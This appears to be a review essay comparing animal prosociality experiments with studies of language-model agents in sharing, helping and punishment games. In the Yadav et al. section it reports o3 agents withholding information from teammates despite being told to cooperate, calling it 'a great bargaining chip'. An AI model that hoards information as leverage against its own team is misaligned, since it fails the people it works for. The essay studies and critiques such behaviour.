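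*Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* found even more prosocial choices, 79% on average, but each pair was a mother and her offspring sharing a compartment. When the chimpanzees had to choose between feeding themselves and feeding their partner, they preferred to feed themselves. Chimpanzees can probably be generous to relatives and to partners that have helped them. There is much weaker evidence that they will feed any member of their group whenever they lose nothing by doing so.

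### Ten agents with information to share

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave teams of AI agents a choice with almost the same payoffs. Ten copies of one language model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent started with ten of 100 pieces of information, such as a sales figure or a department's budget, and always had two tasks to do. Each task required four specific pieces and earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it.

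A public directory listed which agent held which piece of information. On its turn, an agent could ask others for information, answer their requests and submit finished tasks, with no limit on the number of actions. An agent kept any information it sent, so sending had no effect on its own earnings but could earn the team another $10,000. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

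With perfect cooperation, a task takes two rounds, one to collect the information and one to submit the answer. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The ceiling was 204, the average for a simple program that always asked, answered and submitted at once. It exceeded 200 because agents gradually accumulated pieces they needed for later tasks.

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each:

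| Model | Tasks finished | Share of ceiling | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 79% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 65% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 50% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 39% | 45% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 30% | 66% |
| o3 | 34 | 17% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 6% | 77% |

A figure above 100% means that agents also sent information nobody had asked for.

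Surprisingly, OpenAI's o3 did far worse than o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability, as measured by user ratings, and its score (r = 0.16). With only eight models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

Training to reason at length may partly explain o3's score, by making models more calculating. Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models reduced cooperation in groups. But o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro are also reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the score.

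### Separating willingness from competence

A team can fail because its members won't share, or because they forget to ask for what they need or to submit finished work. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time.

With requests automated, the system requested every missing piece in every round and the agents only had to answer and submit, so a low score should indicate unwillingness to share. With replies automated, every request got a truthful answer, so a low score should indicate trouble with asking or submitting.

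| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash seems to help when asked but rarely to ask for help itself. The o3 model shows the opposite pattern. It reached 15% when requests were automatic and 95% when replies were automatic. It could do the work, but not when it depended on other copies of itself for information.

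The agents also had to write "private thoughts" in each round, explaining their strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's thoughts but in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one thought, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Text that a model writes on request may not reflect how it made its choice, but here the text matches the behaviour. In a 20-round game, an agent might also hold back information to trade for something later, even though sharing it at once would be better for the team.

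### Unwilling or overloaded?

o3-mini's results are harder to explain as unwillingness to help. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when requests were automatic. An agent that shares freely when its colleagues ask should be just as willing to share when a program asks on their behalf.

The detailed results suggest that o3-mini sent more replies with automatic requests, while finishing about a third as many tasks. It still answered 76.5% of the requests, and the number of messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. Combining these figures gives roughly 220 replies per game in the normal version and 350 with automatic requests. These are rough estimates, since they come from averages that varied a lot between runs.

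A simple calculation shows that occasional refusals could not have done this much damage. Suppose that an agent needs four pieces and that each missing piece has a 76.5% chance of arriving in any round. The chance that a given piece is still missing after k rounds is 0.235^k, so the average number of rounds until all four have arrived is

Σ [1 − (1 − 0.235^k)⁴] ≈ 1.9, summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

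Under perfect cooperation, a task takes 2 rounds, one before submission and one to submit. If it took about 2.9 rounds instead, the team would reach about 68% of the ceiling, but the team actually reached 17%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the agents' failure to submit tasks they could have finished, which has nothing to do with unwillingness to help others. In the normal game, o3-mini's agents submitted 95% of the tasks for which they held all four pieces. With automatic requests, they submitted 61%, or 35 of about 58 tasks.

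The volume of requests may well explain part of the drop. An agent with many messages to answer could lose track of its own tasks, or send the same piece several times and overlook another. GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern. When requests were automatic, it answered a larger share of them (65% instead of 45%) but finished half as many tasks. Yadav and colleagues found phrases about withholding in only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts, in runs that averaged just 27 finished tasks.

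Two facts complicate the overload explanation. The system repeated unanswered requests in every round, so poor answering partly caused the large volume of requests, even if the volume may also have caused poor answering. Both larger Gemini and Claude models also handled the volume of automatic requests well. An experimenter could settle the question by limiting how many requests an agent receives per round. If o3-mini's score rose as the limit fell, overload would be the better explanation.

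Automating replies does not isolate competence perfectly either, because it also spares agents the work of answering. In the normal game, o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks it could have finished, but with automatic replies it submitted all of them. Perhaps it had fewer distractions. It may also have treated the information as more reliable, since agents in the normal game could send false figures, and false figures halved a task's revenue.

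Some of the published numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. Yadav and colleagues give o3-mini's response rate in the normal game as 94.6% in one place and 70.5% in another, and GPT-4.1-mini's as 77% and 16%. Their efficiency figures for teams of 10 and 20 agents also aren't comparable. The figures for 20 agents equal the number of finished tasks divided by 400, which is not how they calculated efficiency for 10. They report that efficiency collapsed when the team doubled, which would support the overload explanation, but as a share of the ceiling, o3-mini's score only fell from 50% to 47%.

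Overall, the case for deliberate withholding is fairly strong for o3, weaker for GPT-5-mini and poor for o3-mini.

### Small bonuses and clearer instructions

Yadav and colleagues tried three ways to improve cooperation. They paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task. They added an explicit protocol to the general appeal to cooperate, under which agents were to request everything they needed, send what others asked for and submit as soon as they could. They also hid the other agents' earnings. The table shows the change in finished tasks for five of the models.

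| Model | Bonus for sharing | Explicit protocol | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +191% | +83% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +75% | +99% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +47% | +78% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +20% | +25% | +29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −5% | +6% | −15% |

With the bonus, o3's total rose from 34 tasks to 100. Yadav and colleagues conclude that bonuses help models that are unwilling to share, while protocols help those that struggle with the work. But GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, even though its near-perfect results with automatic replies suggest that it was competent but unwilling. And although the bonus rewarded only sharing, o3's submission rate rose from 45% to 77%, while the percentage of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%.

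The bonus doesn't prove that o3 was selfish, either. An agent trying to maximise the whole system's revenue could count the extra $1,000 towards it, so the bonus gave both obedient and selfish agents a clearer reason to share.

The researchers hid earnings to discourage competition, but at the same time they removed public system messages and the agents' memory of their earlier thoughts. Any of the three changes could have caused the improvement.

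Some of these measures might also help when cooperating means giving something up. *CoopEval* compared ways to sustain cooperation between language models and found that third-party mediators and contracts with payments between players worked best.

### Helpfulness or obedience?

Unlike the chimpanzees, the AI agents had instructions to cooperate, so a high score could reflect a tendency to help, to follow instructions, or both. Low scores are easier to interpret in one respect, because an agent that understands the instruction and still withholds information is failing to do what it was asked. Such a failure may be the more important finding for a company that wants its agents to work together.

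To measure helpfulness separately, an experimenter could remove the instruction to cooperate and give each agent only its own tasks. Agents would still lose nothing by sharing, and any that kept answering requests would be doing so without being told to. The experimenter would also have to remove a line in the standard prompt that specifies which command to use when someone requests information, since a model could treat it as an instruction to send whatever others ask for.

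The experiment also lacks an equivalent of the empty cage. Some requests could come from an agent that has visibly finished all its work and has no use for the information. A model that answered these as often as any other request would be responding to the request itself, much as the capuchins passed tokens even when the other cage was empty. Answering useful requests more often would be better evidence that the recipient's needs affected the model's choice.

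All eight models date from 2025, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication with newer ones. The successors to o3 may not bargain with their own teams as o3 did.

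## Helping at a cost: rescue, retrieval and sparing animals

In a helping task, unlike in the prosocial choice test, the subject gets nothing for itself and must make an effort so that another individual can reach a goal. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* defines helping as behaviour that has an immediate cost to the helper and benefits only the recipient.

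Helping usually takes only a small effort, such as crossing a room to fetch a stick. The harder problem is that an animal may fetch sticks and open doors because it has a habit of handing things to people, wants company or enjoys playing with the apparatus. The best safeguard is a no-need control, in which the animal can do the same thing but the recipient no longer needs it. An animal that acts just as often in both situations was not responding to the need.

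### Sticks, pens and locked doors

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had adults fail at simple tasks in front of 18-month-old infants and young chimpanzees. According to *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, the adult either could not reach an object, ran into an obstacle, got the wrong result or used the wrong method. In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing more often than in a control condition. Kopp and colleagues report that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru have since helped in similar tasks.

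The chimpanzees also helped, though less reliably. But there were only three, all raised by people, and the adult they helped was their caregiver. They may simply have learned that handing things to her brought rewards.

Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a person they hardly knew. A second experimenter took a stick from this person and left it where only the chimpanzee could get it. The first person then either reached for the stick or just looked at it, and either held up a piece of banana as a reward or had no food. The researchers tested 36 infants in a similar way, with a pen instead of the stick and toys instead of the banana.

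Chimpanzees and infants both handed over the object more often when the person was reaching for it, and a reward made no difference. Among those that saw him reach, 12 of the 18 chimpanzees and 16 of the 18 infants helped at least once. So the chimpanzees weren't handing over sticks indiscriminately or doing it to get banana. However, an outstretched hand could also trigger a habit they had already learned. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) point out in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* that keepers occasionally reward chimpanzees for returning objects, and that habits built on occasional rewards are very persistent.

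Warneken and colleagues then made helping take more effort. Chimpanzees that had already helped had to climb 2.5 metres to get the stick, and infants had to cross some obstacles. Both kept helping, but now equally often whether or not the person was reaching. Warneken and colleagues think the subjects had already learned that he wanted the object. That is plausible, but it leaves the harder version without a working control condition in which the person doesn't need help.

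Their last experiment used a new task and a chimpanzee recipient, so a habit of handing things to people couldn't explain the result. One chimpanzee could unchain a door for another. In the test condition, the food was behind that door. In the control condition, it was behind a different door that neither could open. Over five trials, the nine chimpanzees' release rate rose from 67% to 89% in the test condition and fell from 56% to 39% in the control condition.

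### A peg that helps or hinders

Tennie and colleagues suspected that chimpanzees help by accident. A chimpanzee rattling a box draws attention to it, and an onlooker may then fiddle with whatever is attached. To test this, the researchers gave chimpanzees a peg to pull while another chimpanzee shook a food box next door. Releasing the peg unlocked the partner's box for six of the chimpanzees and locked it for another seven.

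Tennie and colleagues tested two groups of chimpanzees. Releasing a peg unlocked a food box in one group and locked it in the other. At first, both groups released the peg in about 85% of trials, but they soon lost interest. When the chimpanzees could then go and eat the food themselves, the first group released the peg 96% of the time and the second never did. But with a partner at the box, both groups rarely touched the peg. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees don't care how their actions affect others.

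In *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018) object that the chimpanzees failed a test of understanding after the first experiment. They also doubt that the second group ever understood the peg, because its box was already giving out peanuts when training began. That would leave only six usable animals. They add that the helper may not have noticed that its partner needed anything. In six earlier studies, signs of need such as reaching increased helping by an average of 0.73 standard deviations.

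In their *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’* (2018), Jensen, Tennie and Call say that partners did signal, for example by calling or stamping, and that this made helpers less likely to release the peg. Their own figures don't support the second claim, since helpers released the peg in 9% of trials with a signal and 6% without one. The significant result seems to come from a test that compared how often partners signalled with how often helpers acted, which doesn't show whether signalling affected helping.

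Their best evidence is that chimpanzees that almost always released the peg to feed themselves did so in only about 7% of trials when it would feed somebody else. Even though only six animals were tested, this is hard to reconcile with a general wish to help. Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, later also found little helping among chimpanzees. The only one to pass a partner a tool it needed was a mother, who did so twice for her daughter. Bonobos in female pairs sometimes passed the tool.

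The door experiment still suggests that some chimpanzees take another's need into account, though they seem to do so less reliably than the early studies implied.

### Rats and a trapped cagemate

*Animal empathy reconsidered* uses a 2011 experiment by Bartal and colleagues as its test case. Over 12 days, they repeatedly put a rat in an arena where its cagemate was locked in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube, but typically needed about a week to learn how. By the end, 23 of 30 rats were opening it regularly, compared with 5 of 40 when the tube was empty or held a toy rat.

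Rats may free a trapped cagemate because they want company, rather than to help. To test this, Bartal and colleagues changed the arena so that the trapped rat came out into a separate compartment. Nine rats kept opening the tube for a cagemate for about four weeks, but stopped when the tube was empty. All nine had first learned the task in a version that brought the two rats together, so the result doesn't completely rule out a wish for company.

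*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* describes a different experiment with a better control. Rats opened a door to let a soaked rat out of a pool of water, but they left the door shut when the pool was dry, even though opening it would still have brought them company.

*Anxiolytic Treatment* also reports that rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing cagemates but still opened a tube to get chocolate. This suggests that rats help only when they are upset themselves, so they may be trying to end their own distress as much as their cagemate's.

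Interest in the tube or the door may also explain why rodents free trapped companions. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found that rats that had freed others many times later opened an empty box, which looks like habit. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes apparent rescues by mice to interest in the tube. However, in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats trained beforehand to open the door still opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube.

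It is also unclear whether the trapped animal needs help. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, locked hamsters in a tube and found that they kept going back into it. But hamsters may like tubes more than rats do, and Bartal and colleagues recorded more alarm calls when a rat was trapped. The pool experiment avoids this doubt because the need is easier to see.

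### Parrots with tokens they cannot spend

Brucks and von Bayern (2020), in *Parrots voluntarily help each other to obtain food rewards*, taught parrots to trade metal rings for pieces of walnut. They then put two birds in neighbouring compartments. One had ten rings but no access to the experimenter, while the other had access but no rings. The first bird could pass rings to its neighbour through a hole, and only the neighbour would get the nuts.

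In IFLScience's *Selfless parrots help their buddies*, von Bayern says that seven of the eight African grey parrots passed rings in their first trial. According to The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need*, the researchers tested whether the birds were playing or trying to get the rings closer to the experimenter's hand. In some trials the researchers left the neighbouring compartment empty, and in others they blocked the neighbour's access to the experimenter. The grey parrots passed fewer rings in both cases. Blue-headed macaws passed few rings whether or not they had a neighbour.

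The blocked neighbour is an almost perfect no-need control, because the rings, the hole and the other bird are all still there. Its one weakness is that a neighbour unable to trade may also behave differently, for instance by showing less interest in the rings.

The birds swapped roles after each trial, and those that had received more rings gave more back, so some of their generosity may have been reciprocity. In the first trial, though, they didn't know they would swap. They also gave up very little by giving, since they couldn't spend the rings themselves.

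### Tractors, pigs and hay bales

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), language models could spend fuel to avoid killing an animal. Each model controlled two tractors on a simulated farm and had to bring in as much corn as possible. It chose which crop to fetch, and an autopilot steered. When something blocked the way, the autopilot stopped and the model had three options: drive over it using no extra fuel, swerve using a small amount of fuel (usually 2 units from a tank of about 200), or take a longer detour around the whole pasture.

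The obstacles were rocks, hay bales and 18 animals, half farm animals such as pigs and half wild ones such as boars. Hitting a rock reduced the tractor's fuel by 10 and dented it, but driving over a hay bale or an animal had no penalty.

Nine models each played 30 shifts with instructions that said the crew would be scored on crops, teamwork and "your morality", but didn't define morality. A second version didn't mention morality at all. Neither version said that animals counted towards the score.

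| Model | Animals driven over, morality scored | Hay bales driven over, morality scored | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
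| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

Sonnet 5 has no figure in the last column because its reasoning was effectively switched off in that run. It ran over 99% of the animals there.

The percentages are shares of encounters, not of the animals on the farm. Even GPT-4o mini killed only 5.4 of the 18 animals per shift. A spared animal can block the road again and be counted more than once, but counting only first encounters changes no result by more than 5.5 percentage points.

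The rocks served as a check on whether the models understood the task. No model hit more than about 1% of them, so the models had read how much fuel each choice would use, could use the commands, and would use 2 fuel to save 10. Brazilek and colleagues' conclusion that every death was a conscious choice goes a little too far, because a model can understand the controls and still be confused about the animal. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over only three animals, all boars, and in one case it wrote that the boar was "safe to pass".

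The hay bales test whether a model avoids obstacles in general. Terra spared nearly all the animals but flattened 70% of the bales, so general caution can't explain its choices. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided almost everything and often said it didn't want to damage the hay, so general caution could explain its choices.

### Why the instructions leave out the animals

The goal leaves out the animals so that a model has to consider them unprompted. If the instructions gave points for sparing animals, a model that swerved might only be following them. When Brazilek and colleagues added such points, Sonnet 5's rate of hitting animals fell from 19% to 0.6%, and Haiku 4.5's fell from 7.5% to 0.4%.

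However, the models were told that "morality" would be scored, which gave them a partial hint. They still had to infer that morality covers pigs. Without that line, every model with a usable result drove over at least 84% of the animals. In that version, DeepSeek considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, then concluded that "there's no downside to driving over the pig". The low rates in the table therefore reflect how models apply an instruction to be moral more than how they behave without one.

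Even with the instruction, the results were sensitive to other details of the setup. Removing four lines about how to drive reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39% to about 4%, and Sonnet 5's from 18% to about 3%. Removing only the line explaining that the tractor flattens anything in its path except a rock, without penalty, made no significant difference to Gemini's rate. Switching off Haiku 4.5's reasoning raised its rate from 4.5% to 94.3%.

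All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. If the type of animal made no difference, the chance of all nine differing in the same direction would be 0.4%. The models may have been protecting the farmer's property, or they may have treated some of the wild animals as pests.

### Personal and collective reward in a simulated city

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, tested a different kind of sacrifice, with a whole population as the beneficiary. They placed 225 agents, all running the same model, in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. An agent's reward depended on how full its neighbourhood was, written as ρ:

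reward = 2ρ if ρ ≤ 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ if ρ > 0.5

The reward peaks at 1 when a neighbourhood is half full, so the best arrangement is 25 agents in each, for a total reward of 225. An agent gets 0.9 when its neighbourhood is 60% full but only 0.8 when it is 40% full. Agents that consider only their own reward therefore tend to stay in crowded areas, which lowers the total reward.

In one example, an agent running DeepSeek-R1 gave up 0.02 of its own reward to raise the total by 1.40. The figures imply that it moved from a neighbourhood of 26, including itself, to one of 23. Its 25 old neighbours each gained 0.02 and its 23 new ones each gained 0.04. These gains add up to 1.42, or 1.40 after subtracting the agent's own loss.

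Li and colleagues classed an agent's action as altruistic if it raised the total without benefiting the agent, and as egoistic if it lowered the total without making the agent worse off.

| Model | Altruistic | Egoistic | Share of the best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 86% |
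| o3-mini | 0% | 54.5% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 93% |

They call the top three models "altruistic optimizers". They call the others "adaptive egoists" because a public message board made some of them more altruistic. With the board, Qwen's altruistic share rose to 22.7% and o1-mini's to 2.7%, but o3-mini's stayed at zero.

The split is real, but the labels don't fit every model. Qwen took no egoistic actions without the board. A third of its actions hurt both itself and everyone else, which looks like miscalculation. Gemini's percentages match 7 altruistic actions out of 13, so they may come from very few decisions.

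The word "altruistic" is also questionable. Agents were instructed to consider both their own reward and the collective one, so a model that weighs the two is following instructions. The sacrifices may also be temporary. The reward of DeepSeek's agent fell from 0.98 to 0.96, then rose to the maximum of 1 one step later. Everyone gets 1 in the best arrangement, so a self-interested agent that plans ahead might make the same move.

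### What an AI helping test would still need

**A cost the model minds.** Nobody has shown that fuel matters to a language model, any more than credits would in an unequal-pay test. In HarvestBench, the tractors never ran out of it, and Terra brought in the most corn while sparing the most animals. The best sign that the cost has some influence is that higher prices led to more deaths in four of the six models tested. Sonnet 5 drove over about 19% of animals when swerving cost 2 fuel and 38.7% when it cost 8. Economists would express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in deaths for each 1% increase in price:

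ln(38.7/19.0) / ln(8/2) ≈ 0.5

So Sonnet 5's choices depend on how much it has to give up. An experimenter could make the sacrifice more meaningful by giving the tractors so little fuel that each swerve means less corn, although corn matters to the model only because it is the assigned goal.

**A no-need control.** A hay bale isn't a pig without a need. It is a different object, and a model may have learned to write about avoiding pigs whatever the circumstances. A closer equivalent of the parrots' blocked neighbour would keep the pig, the commands and the price, but add that the pig is already walking away and will be clear before the tractor arrives. The measure would then be:

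need effect = share of swerves when the pig is in danger − share of swerves when it is safe

A model that swerves 95% of the time in both cases is reacting to the word "pig". The experimenter would have to check that the model believed the pig was safe. They would also have to add an equally long but irrelevant sentence to the other version, because small changes to the instructions had large effects.

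HarvestBench names the animal and offers a way round it. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), the group behind it, has also built Travel Agent Compassion, a test in which the model has to notice the animal's need without such a hint. The model books tickets for a customer who says, for example, that they love elephants, and the most relevant search result is an elephant ride. CaML reports that every leading model it tested booked the harmful option more often than not. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* describes an automated search of 3,120 transcripts that found no sign that any model had recognized that it was being tested. Of the four models that have taken both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on Travel Agent Compassion and worst on HarvestBench.

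## Punishing unfairness towards someone else

In third-party punishment, someone punishes a wrong that didn't harm them. The punisher gives something up to make the wrongdoer lose something, and the victim is usually no better off.

The standard experiment with people comes from *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), by Fehr and his fellow economist Urs Fischbacher. One player had 100 points and could give some to a second player, who had none and no say. A third player had 50 points and could spend them to reduce the first player's total by three points for each point spent. Almost two thirds of the third players punished unfair divisions, and they punished more severely when the first player gave less. In further experiments, victims punished much more strongly than onlookers did.

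A third player might also punish out of envy, since a first player who gives nothing away has twice as many points. With three players, Fehr and Schmidt's formula adds up the gaps with both of the others and halves each penalty. Spending a point brings the third player two points closer to the first player and one point closer to the second, so it is worthwhile if

α + β/2 > 1

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, reported that victims of unfairness punished but witnesses did not, and that the witnesses felt envy more than moral anger. They also found that people are poor at predicting how they would feel in hypothetical situations, which may have inflated earlier results. The human behaviour that AI agents are compared with is therefore less settled than many AI studies assume.

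### Chimpanzee thieves and cheating fish

In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012), Riedl, Jensen and colleagues let chimpanzees make stolen food fall out of a thief's reach. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the thief had taken their own food, but not when it had taken another chimpanzee's, even if the victim was a relative. Since they punished thefts of their own food, the difference evidently wasn't due to confusion about the apparatus or timidity. Punishing didn't get their food back. Their motive seems to have been anger at their own loss, although a chimpanzee that has just lost its food may be paying more attention.

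Cleaner fish seem to punish unfairness towards someone else, which the chimpanzees would not do. They eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the client's mucus, and a client that gets bitten tends to swim away. A male and a female often serve a client together. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010), in *Punishers benefit from third-party punishment in fish*, replaced the client with a plate holding ordinary food and tastier prawn, and removed the plate when a fish ate prawn. Males chased females that ate prawn, and the females then ate less of it.

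The male punishes an offence against the client, but he has lost a meal too, so under a strict definition he isn't an uninvolved third party. The punishment clearly serves to make the female cooperate so that he can eat for longer, and this doesn't require any concern for the client. The chimpanzee experiment is more informative about motive because it compares the same offence against different victims.

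A language model has no meal to protect, but either stage of its training could have taught it to punish.

### From 15:15 to 16:14

The largest AI experiment of this kind is in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Two simulated players earned 30 points together, and Player 1 divided them. The division was either equal (15:15) or favoured Player 1, from 16:14 to 20:10. The subject, as Player 3, had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero. Player 2 kept the same amount either way.

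Combining six divisions with ten costs gave 60 rounds, each with new players. The subjects were 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated agents, 1,017 from each of four models. Each agent had a persona prompt with one person's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. All subjects rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were after seeing the division and again after choosing.

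The models punished far more often than people did. The odds of punishment were 11.7 times higher for o3-mini, 34.8 times higher for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times higher for DeepSeek-R1. In a situation where people punish half the time, the models would punish about 92%, 97% and 98% of the time, respectively.

People weighed the unfairness against the cost. Converting the regression coefficients from standard deviations back into points suggests that people would accept roughly two points of extra cost for each further point that Player 1 withheld from Player 2. The models instead accepted equal splits but punished most 16:14 splits, and they punished splits that were more unequal at about the same rate. Cost generally influenced the models less than it influenced people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. However, the human stakes were also tiny, since ten points were worth 0.1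 yuan, or a little over one US cent.

### Why a dislike of inequality cannot explain it

Player 3 always has less than Player 1 here, so envy is again a possible motive. Let s be Player 2's share and c the cost of punishing. If Player 3 accepts the division, the shortfalls behind the other two players always add up to 10, so accepting is worth 10 − 5α. If Player 3 punishes, Player 1 has nothing, and Player 3 is 10 − c ahead of Player 1 and s − 10 + c behind Player 2. The value of punishing minus the value of accepting is therefore

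−c + (α/2)(20 − s − c) − (β/2)(10 − c)

Moving from 15:15 to 16:14 adds only α/2 to this, or a quarter of a point if α is 0.5. The formula therefore doesn't predict an abrupt change. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a player would pay up to 1.2 points to punish a 16:14 split and up to 1 point to punish an equal split.

For a 16:14 split, the bracket after α/2 equals 6 − c. If punishing costs 6 points or more, no term in the expression is positive, so no values of α and β can make punishment worthwhile. Yet Liu and colleagues report that the models leaned towards punishment even when the cost was high and the inequality small.

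The models behave more as if they followed a rule that any unequal division deserves punishment. Liu and colleagues connect this to a "correct-answer" bias, a tendency to treat a question as having one right answer and to ignore the details. The rule is also harsh, because the only available punishment takes away all of Player 1's points, so a player who kept 16 instead of 15 loses all 16. It would be useful to know whether the models would choose a smaller fine if given the option, which Fehr and Fischbacher's subjects had.

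### Does emotion guide the choice?

Liu and colleagues think the models use something like emotion to decide whether to punish. When a division was unequal, agents that reported more unpleasant emotions punished more often, and this link was stronger for three of the four models than for people. Three of the models also reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting the division.

The researchers then trained a separate program to predict each choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. Cost accounted for 31% of that reliance for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the pleasantness rating counted most, at 43% and 41%. But if a model rates equal splits as pleasant and all others as unpleasant, its rating also shows whether the split was equal. The program could then predict the choice from either the rating or the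 split, and how much it relied on each would be partly arbitrary.

A second study provides more direct evidence. It left out the emotion questions, and all four models punished less. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that emotion affects the choice, and that the models did not merely inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training text.

The first conclusion is partly right, because the emotion questions clearly affected the choices. But a simpler explanation is that the question cues the answer. Asking how someone feels about a 16:14 split suggests that there is something to feel bad about. The model's own reply may strengthen the effect. Angry people in stories often retaliate, so a model that has just reported a strongly negative emotion may go on to punish because it learned that pattern from its training text. The experiment doesn't rule this out.

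The models' results also fit a cue better in one respect. If the question works by bringing emotion into the decision, it might be expected to have the largest effect on models whose emotion ratings best predict their choices. Adding up the published coefficients gives the opposite order:

| Subject | Strength of the link between pleasantness rating and punishment | Odds of punishing when asked about emotions, compared with not asked |
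|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.73 | × 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | × 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | × 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | × 169 |
| People | 0.19 | × 2.0 |

The link between ratings and choices is measured as the absolute value of their correlation, with cost held constant. GPT-3.5's ratings were only very weakly correlated with its choices, but asking for the ratings had a very large effect. This evidence is only suggestive because there are just four models, and the choices of a model that punishes almost everything vary too little for its ratings to predict much.

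Liu and colleagues ran a control with people, in which some participants solved a simple maths problem and reported the answer on the same kind of grid. This didn't change how often they punished, so the effect didn't come from the extra step of clicking on a grid. Liu and colleagues report no such result for the models. Even if they did, the control couldn't show whether the effect came from emotion or from a hint that the division is objectionable, because a maths problem contains no such hint.

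Other controls could help show why asking a model about its emotions increases punishment. An experimenter could ask the model how Player 2 feels, or how unfair the split is, without asking about its own emotions. If punishment rose just as much, the model's own emotion would not be needed to explain the increase. The experimenter could also replace the model's emotion rating with a cheerful one before it chooses whether to punish. If it then stopped punishing, the written rating would be causing much of the effect. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for emotion-related activity inside the models, which would be most informative in rounds where nobody has asked about emotions.

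### How instructions can suggest the answer

*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* describes a nearly identical game within a simulation called ProSim. The players were 104 people and 104 agents from each of five models. People again punished less as the split became more equal or the cost rose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to the human pattern, but punished very unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair splits and largely ignored the cost. Llama 3 also punished often, but its rate of punishment varied less with the split and the cost. Qwen 2.5 rarely punished.

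Qwen showed little sensitivity to unfairness or cost, so the researchers' conclusion that language-model agents are sensitive to both is too general a summary of these results.

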